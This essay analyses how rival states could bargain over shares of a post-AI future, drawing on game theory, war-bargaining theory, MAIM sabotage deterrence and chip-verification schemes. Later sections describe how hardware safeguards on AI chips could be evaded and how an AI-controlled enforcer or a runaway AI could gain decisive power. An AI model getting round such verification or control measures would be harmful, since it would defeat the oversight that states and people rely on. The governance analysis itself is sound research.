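With more than two parties, a deal has to be attractive to groups as well as individuals. Suppose three equal rivals agree to take a third of the future each. Two of them could break away, race together against the third, and split the prize if they won. With linear value, this is worthwhile if their joint chance of winning is above two-thirds. In the 10,000-unit race with logarithmic value, each would be risking a guaranteed 3,333 units to get 5,000, which is worthwhile only if their joint chance is above about 95%.

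If any two of the three rivals were certain to defeat the third, no agreement would be stable. Two of them might agree to take half each, but the excluded rival could then offer one of them 60%. Whoever was now left out could make a better offer, and so on forever. Game theorists say that the core is empty, meaning that for every possible division, some group could do better by breaking away.

Even when there is a core, people may not like the divisions in it. Suppose a leading country will win the whole future if it can get chips from either of two suppliers. The only division in the core gives everything to the leading country, because the suppliers would undercut each other until neither got a share. The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, gives the suppliers more. Each party's share is the amount it adds when it joins the deal, averaged over every order in which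 the parties could join one at a time. The leading country gets two-thirds and each supplier gets a sixth. If the country needed chips from both suppliers, all three would get a third.

Tomasik notes that the Shapley value in its basic form works only if what one party gives up is worth just as much to the party that receives it, which isn't true when returns diminish. He mentions three ways to extend the theory to such cases, but they can all give different answers, and he doesn't know which one people would settle on. Forethought notes that anyone can hold out for better terms in collective deals, as under constitutions that require unanimity.

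### Whether the strong should get more

If stronger countries get larger shares, every country has a reason to become stronger before it negotiates. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) studies two sides that first choose how much to spend on weapons and then divide some disputed land without fighting. If the two sides are alike, each gets half of the land whatever rule they use to divide it, so the weapons are wasted, but how much they spend on them depends on the rule.

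The two sides spend most on arms when the bargaining rule gives them equal gains over what they would get by fighting, because a better-armed side would do better in a fight and can therefore demand more. They spend less under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, and least under equal sacrifice, in which each side gives up the same amount compared with the best deal it could have hoped for. Both sides are therefore better off under equal sacrifice.

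The next table applies these rules and Nash's to the 10,000-unit race. Equal gains and equal sacrifice require a point of value to mean the same to each country, but the other two rules don't.

| Rule | US share at 50% odds | US share at 60% odds | US share at 80% odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 50% | 86.3% | 99.6% |
| Nash | 50% | 59.4% | 78.5% |
| Kalai and Smorodinsky | 50% | 57.3% | 74.0% |
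| Equal sacrifice | 50% | 50.5% | 54.3% |

Under Nash's rule, a country that raises its chance of winning by one percentage point gains almost 1% of the entire future. Under equal sacrifice, a country that raises its chance from 50% to 60% increases its share by only half a percentage point.

*Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2017) adds trade to a similar model. If two equal countries expect to fight, each spends half its resources on weapons. They typically spend less if they expect to settle peacefully, but under Nash's rule they always spend something. If they have enough to gain from trade, a rule of equal gains or equal sacrifice can support peace without any weapons. They arm under every rule when they have little to gain from trade, and equal sacrifice is again best for both.

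AI spending is less wasteful than the weapons spending in these models because it also produces useful technology. The models are a better guide to AI spending whose only purpose is to get ahead of a rival.

Under Nash's rule, a country can also gain a larger share by threatening to treat the loser of a race more harshly. Suppose the odds are even and the United States credibly threatens that, if it wins, it will leave China with a hundredth of a unit instead of one. The American chance of winning is unchanged, but China would have more to lose by refusing a deal, so the American share rises from 50% to about 59.5%. China could restore the equal split by making the same threat, but both countries would then be committed to treating the loser much worse if the talks failed.

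Anbarci and colleagues suggest that it is useful for diplomats to keep saying that threats are unacceptable, even though their countries are armed. If negotiators actually give less weight to threats, everyone has less reason to prepare them.

Powerful countries won't sign a deal that is worse for them than racing, but they would sign many that are better than racing and still give them much less than Nash's rule does. A country with an 80% chance of winning should prefer the 54% share it gets from equal sacrifice to a race, but it would be hard to get it to accept that rule when another would give it 78.5%. Two evenly matched countries wouldn't have this dispute, because all four rules give them half each, and both would save money by choosing the rule that rewards weapons least.

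## Whether to agree early or late

Rivals have the least to argue about when they are evenly matched, but a race may not stay even for long. They could sign an agreement now or wait until they know more about AI and about what they would be giving up. Learning more before a big decision is usually sensible, but an agreement to share the future is like insurance, which people have to buy before they know whether they will need it.

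### How information destroys insurance

In *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined people whose supply of corn depends on which of two futures comes about. Someone who will be rich in one future and poor in the other can insure himself by trading corn in the good future for corn in the bad one. If somebody announces the outcome before people trade, they can no longer insure themselves, because nobody will give up real corn for corn in a future that won't happen. Hirshleifer concluded that a community of risk-averse people would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet. Economists call this harm the Hirshleifer effect.

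The effect is extreme in Forethought's 10,000-unit race. At even odds, the United States and China can agree to take 5,000 units each. Suppose instead that they learn who will win before they sign. The winner then has no selfish reason to share, so before learning the result, each country faces a coin toss between 10,000 units and 1, which it values as much as a guaranteed 100 units. Each should therefore be willing to give up as much as 4,900 of its 5,000 units to sign before the winner is known.

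The rivals need to settle the shares before they find out who will win. Once they have signed, the news does no harm, provided the agreement holds. Hirshleifer found that people who can trade both before and after an announcement have no reason to avoid it.

People have a reason to learn too much about the future when they can keep what they learn secret. In Hirshleifer's numerical example, one person privately discovers which of two futures is coming. He sells all his claims to corn in the other future and uses the proceeds to raise his holdings in the coming one from 200 units to 333. The total amount of corn doesn't change, so his gain comes entirely from his neighbours. The United States and China likewise each have a reason to spend money on secretly finding out who will win, even if both would be better off if neither knew.

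Partial information can also be harmful. Schlee (2001), in *The Value of Information in Efficient Risk-Sharing Arrangements*, proved that under certain conditions better information makes everyone worse off when people share risks in competitive markets. Two governments negotiating with each other are not a competitive market, so the case for an early sharing agreement has to be proved separately.

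### Why the surplus shrinks

Forethought's proof starts from the fact that a shared estimate of the odds has no predictable drift. If both countries put the American chance of winning at 80% but expected next year's news to raise it to 85%, they should already have said 85%. News can still move the estimate, but its possible future values must average out to today's. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. If pₜ is today's estimate and pₜ₊₁ is tomorrow's,

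E[pₜ₊₁] = pₜ

The proof also uses the shape of the surplus. On a graph against the American chance of winning, p, the surplus is a hill with its top at 50%, and the slopes get steeper on the way down. Moving away from even odds therefore costs more surplus than moving the same distance towards them adds. In mathematical terms, the second derivative of the surplus,

−16 (ln 10)² × (10^(4p) + 10^(4(1 − p)))

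is negative at every value of p. By Jensen's inequality, the average surplus after any news can be no larger than the surplus today.

For example, when the United States has an 80% chance of winning, the surplus is about 8,409 units. Suppose news is about to move the chance to 70% or 90%, with equal probability. The surplus would rise to 9,353 at 70% and fall to 6,016 at 90%. The average is about 7,685, so the two countries would lose an average of about 724 units by waiting.

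The result doesn't depend on the logarithm. With square-root value, the same news would reduce the average surplus from about 3,135 units to 2,939, a fall of 6% compared with 9% for logarithmic value. If both countries had linear value, there would be no surplus to reduce.

Waiting does no harm if no news arrives, and little harm if the race is close and the news is minor. At even odds, news that moved the American chance to 40% or 60% would lower the surplus from 9,800 units to 9,709, a loss of under 1%. But news that settled the race would eliminate the surplus. The best reason to agree early is therefore that a sudden change, such as a breakthrough, could put one country far ahead within weeks.

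### Who would rather wait

The missing 724 units still exist. If the countries still reach a deal after the news, they will have the full 10,000 units to divide, but on different terms, which may suit one of them better.

Suppose each country always gets its certainty equivalent plus half of the surplus.

| | US share | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| They sign now, at 80% | 5,789 | 4,211 |
| They sign later, after a fall to 70% | 5,308 | 4,692 |
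| They sign later, after a rise to 90% | 6,989 | 3,011 |
| What waiting is worth today | 6,091 | 3,759 |

The last row gives the certain amount that each country values as much as the gamble of waiting. The United States, the favourite, gains 301 units by waiting and China loses 452, so the United States has a reason to wait. Forethought answers that China could compensate the United States for signing now. If China gave up an extra 375 units, for example, both countries would be better off than if they waited.

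The room for such a payment is only about 150 units, much less than the 724-unit fall in the surplus. If the two countries are sure to reach a deal eventually, all they lose by waiting is certainty about its terms. Waiting is much more dangerous if the favourite might pull so far ahead that it no longer wants to negotiate.

The favourite's wish to wait also depends on how the countries divide the surplus. If each country's share matched its chance of winning, the United States would get 8,000 units now, or either 7,000 or 9,000 later. Waiting would add risk without changing the average, so both countries would prefer to sign at once, even without a side payment.

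All this assumes that the two countries have the same beliefs, that the terms are enforceable and that neither country's preferences will change.

Countries with different beliefs may both want to wait. Hirshleifer's example is a horse race that costs $100 to run, though knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. If several owners each expect to make $90 by betting on their own horse, they will share the cost of the race. Similarly, if Washington and Beijing each expect the next generation of models to show that it is ahead, both will want to see the results before they negotiate.

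Waiting is also better if it makes the deal much easier to enforce. Suppose a deal signed today, on the terms in the table, has a 50% chance of holding, while one signed after the news has a 90% chance. If the deal fails, the countries race. Signing today is then worth about 3,030 units to the United States and 160 to China, while waiting is worth about 5,320 and 1,980. Both should wait in this case, so better enforcement could matter more than the shrinking surplus.

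### Winning first and offering a deal afterwards

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recommends the opposite order. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that the United States and its allies should build a lead of perhaps two years and, once it is clear they will win, offer China and other adversaries a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, the adversaries would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. They would agree because they would know they couldn't win, and the United States would avoid a last-ditch attack on its AI projects.

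Aschenbrenner thinks an earlier treaty would be too easy to break. He argues that nuclear arms control worked in the 1980s because both superpowers kept thousands of weapons, so a country that secretly built some more would have gained little. If a lead of a few months in AI is decisive, a country could win the race with a secret crash programme.

Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning and a late offer gives the loser 100 units, ten times what it has today. The table shows what each approach is worth to each country before anyone knows who will win.

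| | Worth to the US | Worth to China |
|---|---|---|
| Race, and the winner offers nothing | 1,585 | 6 |
| Race, and only the US would make a late offer | 1,572 | 251 |
| Race, and either winner would make a late offer | 3,949 | 251 |
| Early deal with shares that match the odds | 8,000 | 2,000 |

An American plan to make a late offer improves China's prospects about 40 times, and the United States gives up 13 units. But the plan does nothing for the United States if China wins. Aschenbrenner writes that if America and its allies lose, "we risk it all", and a country with that fear should want insurance against losing more than most countries do.

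He could reply that a promise from Beijing couldn't be trusted, which would make the last two rows of the table unrealistic. His own proposal has the same enforcement problem. Under a late offer, the loser is too weak to cheat, but nothing forces the winner to keep its promise.

The late offer makes most sense for a country that is almost certain to win. But according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), supporters of the strategy generally don't predict an American victory with confidence, and they regard China as a serious contender. Aschenbrenner himself says China has a clear path to being competitive.

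The strategy also gives the follower a reason to attack early. China would know that its bargaining power was about to disappear, so it would do best to sabotage American data centres before the lead became decisive. Aschenbrenner expects both sides to feel this temptation. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that portraying AI as a contest for national survival makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. In *Panda vs. Eagle*, Brakel (2024) thinks cooperation with China would serve American interests much better.

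A person can want a strong American lead and still favour talks with China before either side wins. In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Beall (2025) wanted the United States to out-compete China commercially and militarily, but said that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived". He favoured a narrow dialogue with Beijing, which might lead to a deal if the two sides could verify it.

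### Signing away something nobody understands

An early agreement may be unwise even if both sides mean to keep it. We don't let children sign long-term employment contracts, because they may not understand what they are giving up. Governments that divide the galaxies before anyone has left the solar system could have the same problem.

Forethought cites the Russian voucher programme as a historical warning. From October 1992, 150 million Russians could each collect a voucher for 25 rubles, or about five cents. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993) calculated from early auctions that all of Russian industry was selling for between $5 billion and $10 billion, about the value of one large American company. ZIL, a truck and limousine maker with over 100,000 employees and a lot of Moscow property, was worth about $16 million. Per employee, Russian manufacturers were worth a thousandth as much as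 American ones.

Forethought seems to exaggerate when it says most people sold their vouchers almost immediately. In June 1994, the programme's last month, The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out On Voucher Privatization* reported a poll in which 30% of Russians had sold their vouchers for cash, 12% had given them away and 12% had done nothing with them. About 46% had invested them, though some chose unlicensed funds whose directors vanished with the money.

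The sellers may not have been foolish either. Boycko and colleagues thought prices were low partly because factories were outdated and partly because buyers expected workers, managers and the government to take about 99% of what should have gone to shareholders. In the surveyed firms, insiders owned about 70% of the shares on average. The price of a voucher doubled when President Yeltsin defeated a hostile parliament in October 1993, apparently because property seemed safer.

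Some people sold their vouchers because they needed money and didn't understand shares. Others probably sold because they understood that a share is worth little if nobody protects its owner. Waiting and learning would have helped only the first group. A weak country that holds a promised tenth of the future might sell it cheaply for either reason.

Governments can hire better advisers than most Russians had in 1992, but no adviser can list everything a share of the future might include. This weakens the argument from Hirshleifer. *The Value of Information in Risk-Sharing Environments with Unawareness*, a 2018 working paper, gives examples in which people haven't thought of some possibilities and public information makes some people better off at others' expense instead of harming everyone.

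A country's values may also change. Suppose China has an even chance of winning, values resources logarithmically, and accepts 1,000 units, ten times the minimum it would take. If its people later decide that every galaxy matters equally, they will see that they gave up a race worth 5,000 units on average. A share equal to China's chance of winning would have protected it from this mistake, but China could still discover that it had agreed to something immoral.

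Better understanding may come soon, since AI could speed up research on ethics and politics as well as on weapons. *Incomplete risk sharing arrangements and the value of information* (Eckwert and Zilcha, 2003) describes a general trade-off in which information leads to better decisions but leaves fewer risks to share. Which effect is larger depends partly on how much people can insure. *Value of Information in Competitive Economies with Incomplete Markets* (Gottardi and Rahi, 2007) shows that information can't help if people can already insure against everything, but typically can if many kinds of insurance are missing. No treaty could cover every possible result of superintelligence, so there is a good case for learning more before agreeing.

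But the same progress that makes countries wiser may also reveal who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that treaties can take years to negotiate, and that superintelligence might not speed this up much. If history had run ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. Countries that wait for better advice could end up negotiating in a hurry, after one of them has lost its bargaining power.

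### Caps, voiding clauses and review dates

Rivals could get much of the insurance without committing the whole future. Forethought suggests capping what anyone could stake at, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. In the 10,000-unit race, the winner would then keep 9,000 units and give the loser 1,000. At even odds, each country values this arrangement at 3,000 units, compared with 100 for the race and 5,000 for an equal split. A 10% cap preserves about 87% of the benefit of an equal split when measured in points of value, and about 63% with square-root value.

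A cap works this well because of diminishing returns, and it also limits the damage if the agreement proves to be a mistake. A World Bank evaluation of mass privatisation praised a similar limit in Estonia, where vouchers could buy only minority stakes in companies that already had a controlling investor. This made the vouchers more likely to keep their value.

The countries could also agree early on who will own what and decide later how anyone may use it. They would then be insured before they knew who would win the race, and could trade again once they understood more. To gain time for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreement, perhaps a temporary one, that nobody will send probes to settle space beyond the solar system without wide approval.

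Voiding clauses are more dangerous. Courts can already release people from contracts they signed under duress or by mistake, and Forethought suggests going further by letting an agreed future AI model act as arbiter and cancel a deal that was clearly unwise when the parties made it. But the winner would have an enormous incentive to claim that the deal had been unwise. If there were a one-in-five chance that the arbiter would cancel an equal split after the race, each country would value the agreement at about 2,290 units instead of 5,000. The clause would do much less harm if the arbiter had to rule before anyone knew the winner.

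Forethought also considers temporary agreements, and cites the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 as a partial precedent. Seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica, and several of the claims overlapped. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2013), the treaty froze these claims without rejecting them, and none of the seven has since given up its claim. Freezing the claims let the countries cooperate without first settling them.

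The Antarctic Treaty had no expiry date, but under Article XII, as printed in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1975), any country with a vote could call a conference to review the treaty after it had been in force for 30 years. Even the possibility of a review affected people's expectations. A study of American interests in Antarctica, available from the document archive The Black Vault, warned that the treaty could face major revision or even elimination in 1991, and recommended reviewing those interests beforehand. In 1988, countries negotiated a *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, but it never came into force, and in 1991 they agreed to ban mining instead.

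If a treaty review fails, the old terms normally continue, so a country gains little by refusing to agree. If the treaty expires, the alternative to a new agreement is a race, so the stronger country can demand better terms.

Both countries would therefore start racing before the expiry date. Suppose they have agreed to share everything equally for 20 years. In the last year, a country that breaks the agreement loses one year of sharing and might gain everything that comes afterwards. Its rival knows this, so it has a reason to break the agreement a year earlier, and so on back towards the beginning. Forethought accepts that the original deal might unravel in this way. The agreement on Antarctica was under less pressure, because no country could have used a head start there to dominate the others.

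A temporary agreement could still be useful if the countries used the time to make a permanent one enforceable. But if it ended in a race for everything at even odds, each country's long-term prospects would again be worth only 100 units, while a permanent promise to give the loser a tenth would be worth 3,000.

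## Why a winner might break the agreement and what could hold it

A permanent promise to give the loser a tenth of the future is valuable only if the winner keeps it. Once the race is over, the winner might be strong enough to take everything, and the loser too weak to stop it. Political scientists study the same problem in war, where it can make countries fight even though both would rather have made a deal.

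### Why rivals fight when both would prefer a deal

War destroys lives and property, so there is almost always some peaceful settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asks why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one.

One reason is that each side knows things the other doesn't and has an incentive to lie about them. In 1904 Japan's chief of staff gave his country an even chance of beating Russia, while Russian leaders were almost sure they would win. The Japanese had better intelligence but couldn't share it without giving away their plans. The Russians wouldn't have believed Japan if it had simply said it was strong, since a weak country would have said the same.

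Another possible reason is that both sides want something indivisible, such as a holy site. Fearon thinks countries can usually get round this by adding something else to the bargain. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that indivisibility is never the real obstacle. If a war would give each side a 50% chance of getting the site, they could toss a coin for it and avoid the losses of a war. If they fight instead, it must be because they don't trust each other to accept the result of the toss.

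That lack of trust is a commitment problem, which Fearon illustrates with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often enforce promises by threatening to stop cooperating, but a dead gunslinger can't retaliate. A country that lost to a rival with a decisive strategic advantage would be in much the same position.

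Commitment problems also arise when one side is getting stronger. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of the Russian army. A Russian promise not to exploit its future strength in the Balkans might have suited everyone, but Fearon thinks it would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He adds that a declining country may start a war even if it never expects its rival to attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later.

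Powell gives a general condition for when such bargains fail. They break down when one side's power is about to grow by more than the surplus from not fighting. Suppose both sides are patient and risk-neutral, war would destroy a fraction d of the prize, and the rising side's chance of winning is about to increase by Δ. The declining side will attack now if

Δ(1 − d) > d.

If war would destroy a tenth of the prize, a rise of just over 11 percentage points in one country's chance of winning is enough to make attacking first the better choice for the other. If AI were about to raise that chance from 50% to 100%, the other country would do better to attack first unless war would destroy at least a third of the prize. A nuclear war might well destroy that much.

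The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the theory to a conflict between people and AI systems, and notes that rivals may be able to keep adjusting a bargain if power shifts gradually. Sudden jumps are more dangerous, and AI capabilities might jump when developers train systems with more computing power or use them to speed up AI research. The same reasoning applies to two countries. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats commitment problems as the larger of Fearon's two main dangers in the period before advanced AI arrives. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise expect preventive war to be more likely if a country can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its adversaries. A sharing agreement that people could trust would therefore remove a reason to attack the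 leader, as well as insuring the loser.

### When breaking the deal pays

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to take 5,000 units each in the 10,000-unit race, and one of them is thinking of seizing everything. If it succeeds, it will have 10,000 units. If it fails, its rival will leave it with 1. On the logarithmic curve, success is worth 4 points, failure is worth 0, and keeping the agreement is worth 3.7. The country should break the agreement only if its chance of success is above about 92.5%. If value were linear, a chance above 50% would be enough.

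The 92.5% is also the highest chance of winning at which a country would agree to an equal split, because breaking the deal is the same gamble as refusing to sign it.

The figure also depends on how badly a failed attempt would end. The table shows the chance of success above which a country should try to seize everything.

| A failed attempt leaves | Logarithm | Square root | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
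| 1 unit | 92.5% | 70% | 50% |
| 1,000 units | 70% | 57% | 44% |
| 2,500 units | 50% | 41% | 33% |
| 4,000 units | 24% | 20% | 17% |

If the punishment for cheating is a fine of 1,000 units, even a very cautious country should cheat if it has a one-in-four chance of success. So diminishing returns protect the agreement only when a failed attempt would be a disaster for whoever made it.

Diminishing returns offer no protection when an attempt to break the agreement is sure to succeed. Having 10,000 units is still worth 0.3 points more than having 5,000, so a country certain of getting 10,000 has no selfish reason to settle for 5,000. A decisive strategic advantage makes the attempt safe. A government may also overestimate its chances and break the agreement when it should have kept it.

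A smaller promise is less tempting to break. If the winner has to give up only a tenth of the future, it keeps 9,000 units. On the logarithmic curve, it should not risk them for the last 1,000 unless it is 98.9% sure of success. The other country, with 1,000 units, has less to lose and should gamble if its chance of success is above 75%, but it will usually be the weaker one.

Forethought points out that both parties could accept some chance of an agreement collapsing if its terms were attractive enough. The main danger is that one country relies on the deal while the other prepares to break it. Suppose a country that trusts the agreement stops competing, and its chance of winning falls from 50% to 10% if its rival cheats. On the logarithmic curve, an equal split is still better than a race if the agreement has at least a 49% chance of holding. On the square-root curve, it needs at least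 a 66% chance. Most people would want better odds for a treaty about the whole future, but a written promise alone might not reach even these.

### The trouble with a strong enforcer

If the winner has a decisive strategic advantage, no one else is strong enough to force the winner to keep the agreement, so it can't rely on an outside enforcer.

Once somebody has a decisive advantage, the agreement can't rely on outside force to make them keep a promise about how to use it. So before the race is decided, the parties must either prevent anyone from gaining such an advantage or ensure that something within the winner, such as its AI systems, its laws or its sense of honour, will make it keep the promise.

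But an outside force can deter a grab without being certain to stop it. If a country has logarithmic value and half the future, the force only has to keep the chance of a successful grab below 92.5%. A country with linear value is much harder to deter, because its chance of success must stay below 50%.

### Growing in step

Forethought first suggests that the two countries grow together and keep roughly the balance they agreed on. If one grows too fast or starts to grab resources, the other retaliates. This replaces one large test of the agreement with a long series of small ones.

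The threat of retaliation could keep a country in the agreement. Suppose a country gets 3 points a year while it cooperates, 4 points in the year it cheats, and 1 point in every later year, because its rival retaliates. Cheating gains it 1 point now and loses it 2 points in each later year, so it should cooperate if it values each year at least a third as much as the year before.

According to Forethought, this requires that each side can see what the other has, that no single act of cheating is decisive, and that both care enough about the future. In the example, if one year of cheating were enough to win the race, the cheater would get 4 points every year forever and never face retaliation. Patience would then make cheating more attractive, because a patient country would care more about the later years.

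The agreement is therefore most vulnerable to a secret breakthrough. Forethought accepts that a country might find it fairly easy to build up the crucial technologies in secret. If AI made technology advance ten times faster, annual inspections would leave as much room for surprises as inspections every ten years do today.

A leader could help by giving away part of its lead. Fearon observes that a rising country may have reason to limit its own strength to avoid a preventive attack. In the old European balance of power, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains, and sometimes did. The leader in an AI race could share chips or models whenever it got too far ahead. It would have to do this while it still feared an attack, because it would have much less reason to share once that fear had passed.

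### Staying vulnerable

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. A country that could shoot down its rival's missiles could attack without fear of retaliation, so by agreeing to stay vulnerable, each made its promise not to attack more believable. Forethought suggests that rivals in AI might similarly keep some way of disabling each other's systems.

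The best-known proposal of this kind is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from *Superintelligence Strategy* by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). It is named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the sabotage could range from cyberattacks to destroying data centres, and the threat alone might make countries hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for ever. They want countries to use the time to develop better arrangements, such as AI-assisted inspections and jointly controlled off-switches.

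Critics mostly doubt that the threat of sabotage would work as well as the nuclear one. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence had clear red lines, whereas nobody has defined what counts as a bid for superintelligence. It would also be hard to see what a rival was doing, prove who had carried out an act of sabotage, or be sure that the sabotage would achieve much. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* raises similar objections and questions whether sabotage could prevent a rival from making progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses on the difficulty of reliably observing a rival's progress.

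*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. On this view, the impulse to sabotage will exist anyway, and the question is whether countries can make it stable. That seems a good reason to agree on red lines and inspections, but it doesn't show that countries would see the red lines in time. Sabotage has to come before the lead is decisive, and perhaps neither side will know when that is. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also says stability depends on each side being able to see and sabotage the other's projects. A country that hid or hardened its data centres would undermine the arrangement.

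False alarms are a danger too. Suppose two countries are sharing equally and one suspects the other of secretly preparing to seize everything. If it does nothing and the suspicion is correct, it will be left with 1 unit. If it sabotages the project, the agreement collapses and they race at even odds. On the logarithmic curve, it should sabotage the project only if it is at least 46% sure. A country with linear value loses nothing by going back to an even race, so the slightest suspicion would justify sabotage. Deterrence is much safer between countries that would lose a lot if the deal collapsed.

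Even if mutual vulnerability works perfectly, it only stops any country from winning outright. The countries would still need to carry out the agreed division, and their threats would be most useful against a rival that was visibly taking more than its share.

### Machines that keep the promise

A winner might be unable to break its word if it had handed the decision to AI systems beforehand. Forethought describes two versions. In one, each country puts AI in charge of retaliation, so that the AI punishes cheating even if the country's leaders would rather not. The Soviet "Dead Hand" system served a similar purpose for nuclear weapons, but AI could respond to small violations with small penalties. In the other version, a country might install AI systems that would damage its own assets if it broke the agreement, and let its rival inspect those systems.

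The penalty has to be at least as large as the gain from cheating. To protect a promise of half the future against a winner that is certain of success, the system would have to be able to destroy half of everything the winner controlled, or a tenth if the promise were a tenth. In either case, the system could do that damage by mistake.

The rival would also have to know that the AI would do this, which is impossible with current methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, note that an AI's behaviour comes from training, not from code that developers write line by line. Training sets billions or trillions of numbers inside the model, and nobody can say with certainty why it made a particular choice or how it would act in an unfamiliar situation. Holding a decisive advantage would be an extremely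 unfamiliar situation. The winner could also secretly build a second AI without the commitment and use it to disable the first.

The two countries could instead build an enforcer together. Forethought imagines an impartial military, controlled by AI, with enough force to deter either side from breaking the deal. The problem with the old idea of a world police is that whoever seized it would control the world. Forethought thinks jointly designed AI might avoid this problem if both sides could check its motives and make it impossible to tamper with.

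An enforcer that can overpower both countries would itself have the decisive advantage, and an error in its goals could be worse for everyone than losing the race. A weaker enforcer would be less dangerous, and if the two countries are about equally strong, it only has to be strong enough to tip the balance against whichever of them attacks. But its strength would have to grow as fast as theirs, and each country would worry that the other had hidden a back door in the enforcer's design.

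### Becoming too entangled to fight

Countries that depend on each other also have more to lose by breaking the agreement. The early members of what became the European Union gradually merged their trade policies, competition rules and, in many cases, currencies, partly to make another war between them unthinkable. Forethought suggests that the United States and China could centralise functions they now duplicate. It also cites a proposal by Goldstein and Salib for major powers to develop frontier AI jointly, which would leave none of them with a separate AI to race with.

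France and Germany haven't fought since 1945, but they also shared a powerful ally and a common enemy, so merging is only part of the reason. Members can also leave, as Britain did in 2020 after 47 years. Leaving was expensive, but it didn't let Britain take over the other members.

A country that left a shared AI project could be much more dangerous, because it might take a copy of the model with it. Shared development protects both sides only if neither can run the AI alone. They could try to ensure this by splitting the model or the computing power between them, but each would then have a reason to learn how to replace the other's half. The early stages are especially risky, because each country has to give up some independence before it can be sure the other has done the same.

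### Checking the chips

All these arrangements depend on knowing what the other side is doing. AI chips are the most promising thing to watch, because they are expensive, few companies can make them, and frontier AI needs thousands of them.

Scher and colleagues propose tracking chips to verify a halt to the development of superintelligence. Countries in a sharing agreement would need much the same information. Intelligence agencies and police would first find existing chips, using supply records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would need physical access at first, because the mechanisms for chips to report on themselves still need development.

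*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a mechanism that could help enforce such an agreement. Each AI chip would have a second processor inside a tamper-resistant case. This processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had done, or block forbidden uses. If the two sides didn't trust each other's engineers, each could supply its own processor, and the device would shut down whenever the two processors gave conflicting results.

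Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished chips. If they sampled one in 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 tampered chips, and a 99% chance if there were 5,000. A large secret project would therefore be hard to supply without detection. But with 100 tampered chips, the chance falls to about 10%, and a thief might need only one to steal a powerful model.

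Aarne and Petrie distinguish agreements that only verify what people do from agreements in which the chips enforce the rules. Enforcement creates a new danger, because a country that found a way round the rules could race ahead while everyone else's chips were still bound by them. It might also be able to switch off its rivals' chips. If every major power had to approve each update to the rules, and chips locked when the old rules expired, a power that had secretly freed its own chips could lock everyone else's by refusing to sign. Allowing some of the powers to extend the old rules would prevent this, but they might abuse that right too.

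### How much the first cheat gains

To judge whether such an agreement would last, Aarne and Petrie compare two equal powers that can either comply or secretly cheat. Compliance is worth 1. U(W) is the value of winning the race, P(doom) is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe for both, and P(W|D) is the chance that the side that cheats first goes on to win. Losing is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. Neither side has a reason to cheat if

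U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

In their example, winning is worth 1.5 times as much as complying, and a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. The agreement is then stable as long as the first side to cheat has less than about a 74% chance of winning. They think quick detection could keep that chance well below 74%. If a rival notices at once, the cheating side gains almost no head start and its chance stays near 50%.

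The same formula applies to Forethought's race. With logarithmic value, winning is worth 4 and an equal split is worth 3.7, so winning is worth only 1.08 times as much. The next table compares several cases.

| | Value of winning | Cheating pays above, with no risk of catastrophe | Cheating pays above, with a 10% risk | Risk that would deter even a certain winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 1.08 | 92.5% | Never | 7.5% |
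| Square root | 1.42 | 70% | 78% | 30% |
| Aarne and Petrie's example | 1.5 | 67% | 74% | 33% |
| Linear | 2 | 50% | 56% | 50% |

A modest risk of catastrophe can deter a country from breaking the agreement even when it is sure to beat its rival, which no outside enforcer could do. On the logarithmic curve, the extra half of the future is not worth a 7.5% chance of losing everything to a runaway AI.

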